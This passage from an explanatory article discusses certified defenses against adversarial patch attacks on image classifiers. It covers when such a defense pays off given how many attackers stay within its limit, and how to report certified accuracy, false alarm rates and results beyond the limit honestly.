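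But widening the limit has been much less successful for defenses that recover the correct label when there are several patches. In Zhou and colleagues' MRCert experiments, neither PatchCURE nor the voting defense could certify a single image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more. On the 75 cm sign, a 48×48 patch is a sticker 16 cm wide. Gradual improvements to masking are also unlikely ever to handle dozens of scattered pieces.

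### How many attackers have to obey

Much of the disagreement is about how many attacks stay within the limit. Goodfellow suggests choosing a defense according to how often attackers will be present, and his reasoning extends easily to attackers who exceed the limit.

Suppose a share $q$ of inputs carries an attack, and a share $s$ of those attacks stays within the limit. Let $a_0$ be the clean accuracy without the defense, $a$ the clean accuracy with it, and $c$ the certified accuracy. As a pessimistic assumption, attacks always succeed against the undefended model, and attacks beyond the limit always succeed against both models. The defense then improves overall accuracy for certain if

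$$q\,s\,c > (1-q)(a_0 - a)$$

For PatchCleanser with a 2% patch, $a_0 - a$ is 0.9 percentage points and $c$ is 62.1%. If every attacker obeys the limit, the defense is worth using once more than 1.4% of inputs carry an attack. If only one attacker in ten obeys, the threshold rises to 12.7%. For Salman and colleagues' narrow-band voting defense, measured against the same undefended network, the threshold would be 29% even if every attacker obeyed.

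This treats all errors as equally harmful, which is unrealistic for most systems likely to be attacked. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 12.7% falls to about 0.14%. A guarantee can therefore be worth having even if most attackers exceed its limit, provided that the defense barely reduces accuracy on clean images and the system can handle the computation.

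This calculation's main weakness is that $s$ can change. Attackers who learn about the limit will exceed it, so $s$ could be high in the first month after deployment and close to zero a year later. It would stay higher if attackers couldn't find out which defense the system uses, or if something outside the model restricted them, like the guards at the entrance. A defender who can update the system may be able to respond once the attacks change, as with spam filters.

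### Reporting a guarantee

A single certified accuracy leaves out most of what a user would need to know, and even careful summaries can omit the conditions on the guarantee. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a blog post for general readers, Xiang and Mittal give PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% together with the 2% square patch it refers to. But when they explain the proof, they write that PatchCleanser "can always make correct predictions" if all the two-mask predictions are correct. A reader could easily miss that this holds only for patches the masks were built to cover.

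A more honest report would first state the region in physical terms, for example "one upright square sticker up to 10.7 cm wide on a 75 cm sign, after cropping to the sign". It would then give results for several patch sizes, shapes and numbers, both separately and for all at once, including any results that are zero.

Zhou and colleagues' additional HiCert results are fairly close to this format. The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet images, $\tau = 0.8$ and a total patch area of 1%.

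| Allowed patches | Certified accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any proportions | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Two squares | 80.2% | 61.2% |

Defending against a second patch barely changes certified accuracy, but more than 60% of correctly classified clean images now trigger a false alarm. Any report on detection therefore needs to include both certified accuracy and the false alarm rate.

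The report should also include attacks beyond the limit, with the defense's settings fixed and known to the attacker. A simple test would keep the masks for a 32-pixel patch and measure accuracy against patches of 33, 48, 64 and 96 pixels, placed wherever the attacker chooses. The results would show whether protection declines gradually or fails abruptly as patches exceed the limit, though they wouldn't be guarantees.

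Gilmer and colleagues offer a way to catch mistakes in such tests. An attacker with a larger patch can always imitate one with a smaller patch, so a defense should never appear to do better as the patch grows. If it does, the attack was probably too weak. Mehrotra and colleagues' defense did slightly better against 2% patches than against 1% patches, but the two figures came from different sets of images, which may explain the rise. Testing every size on the same images would show whether it does.
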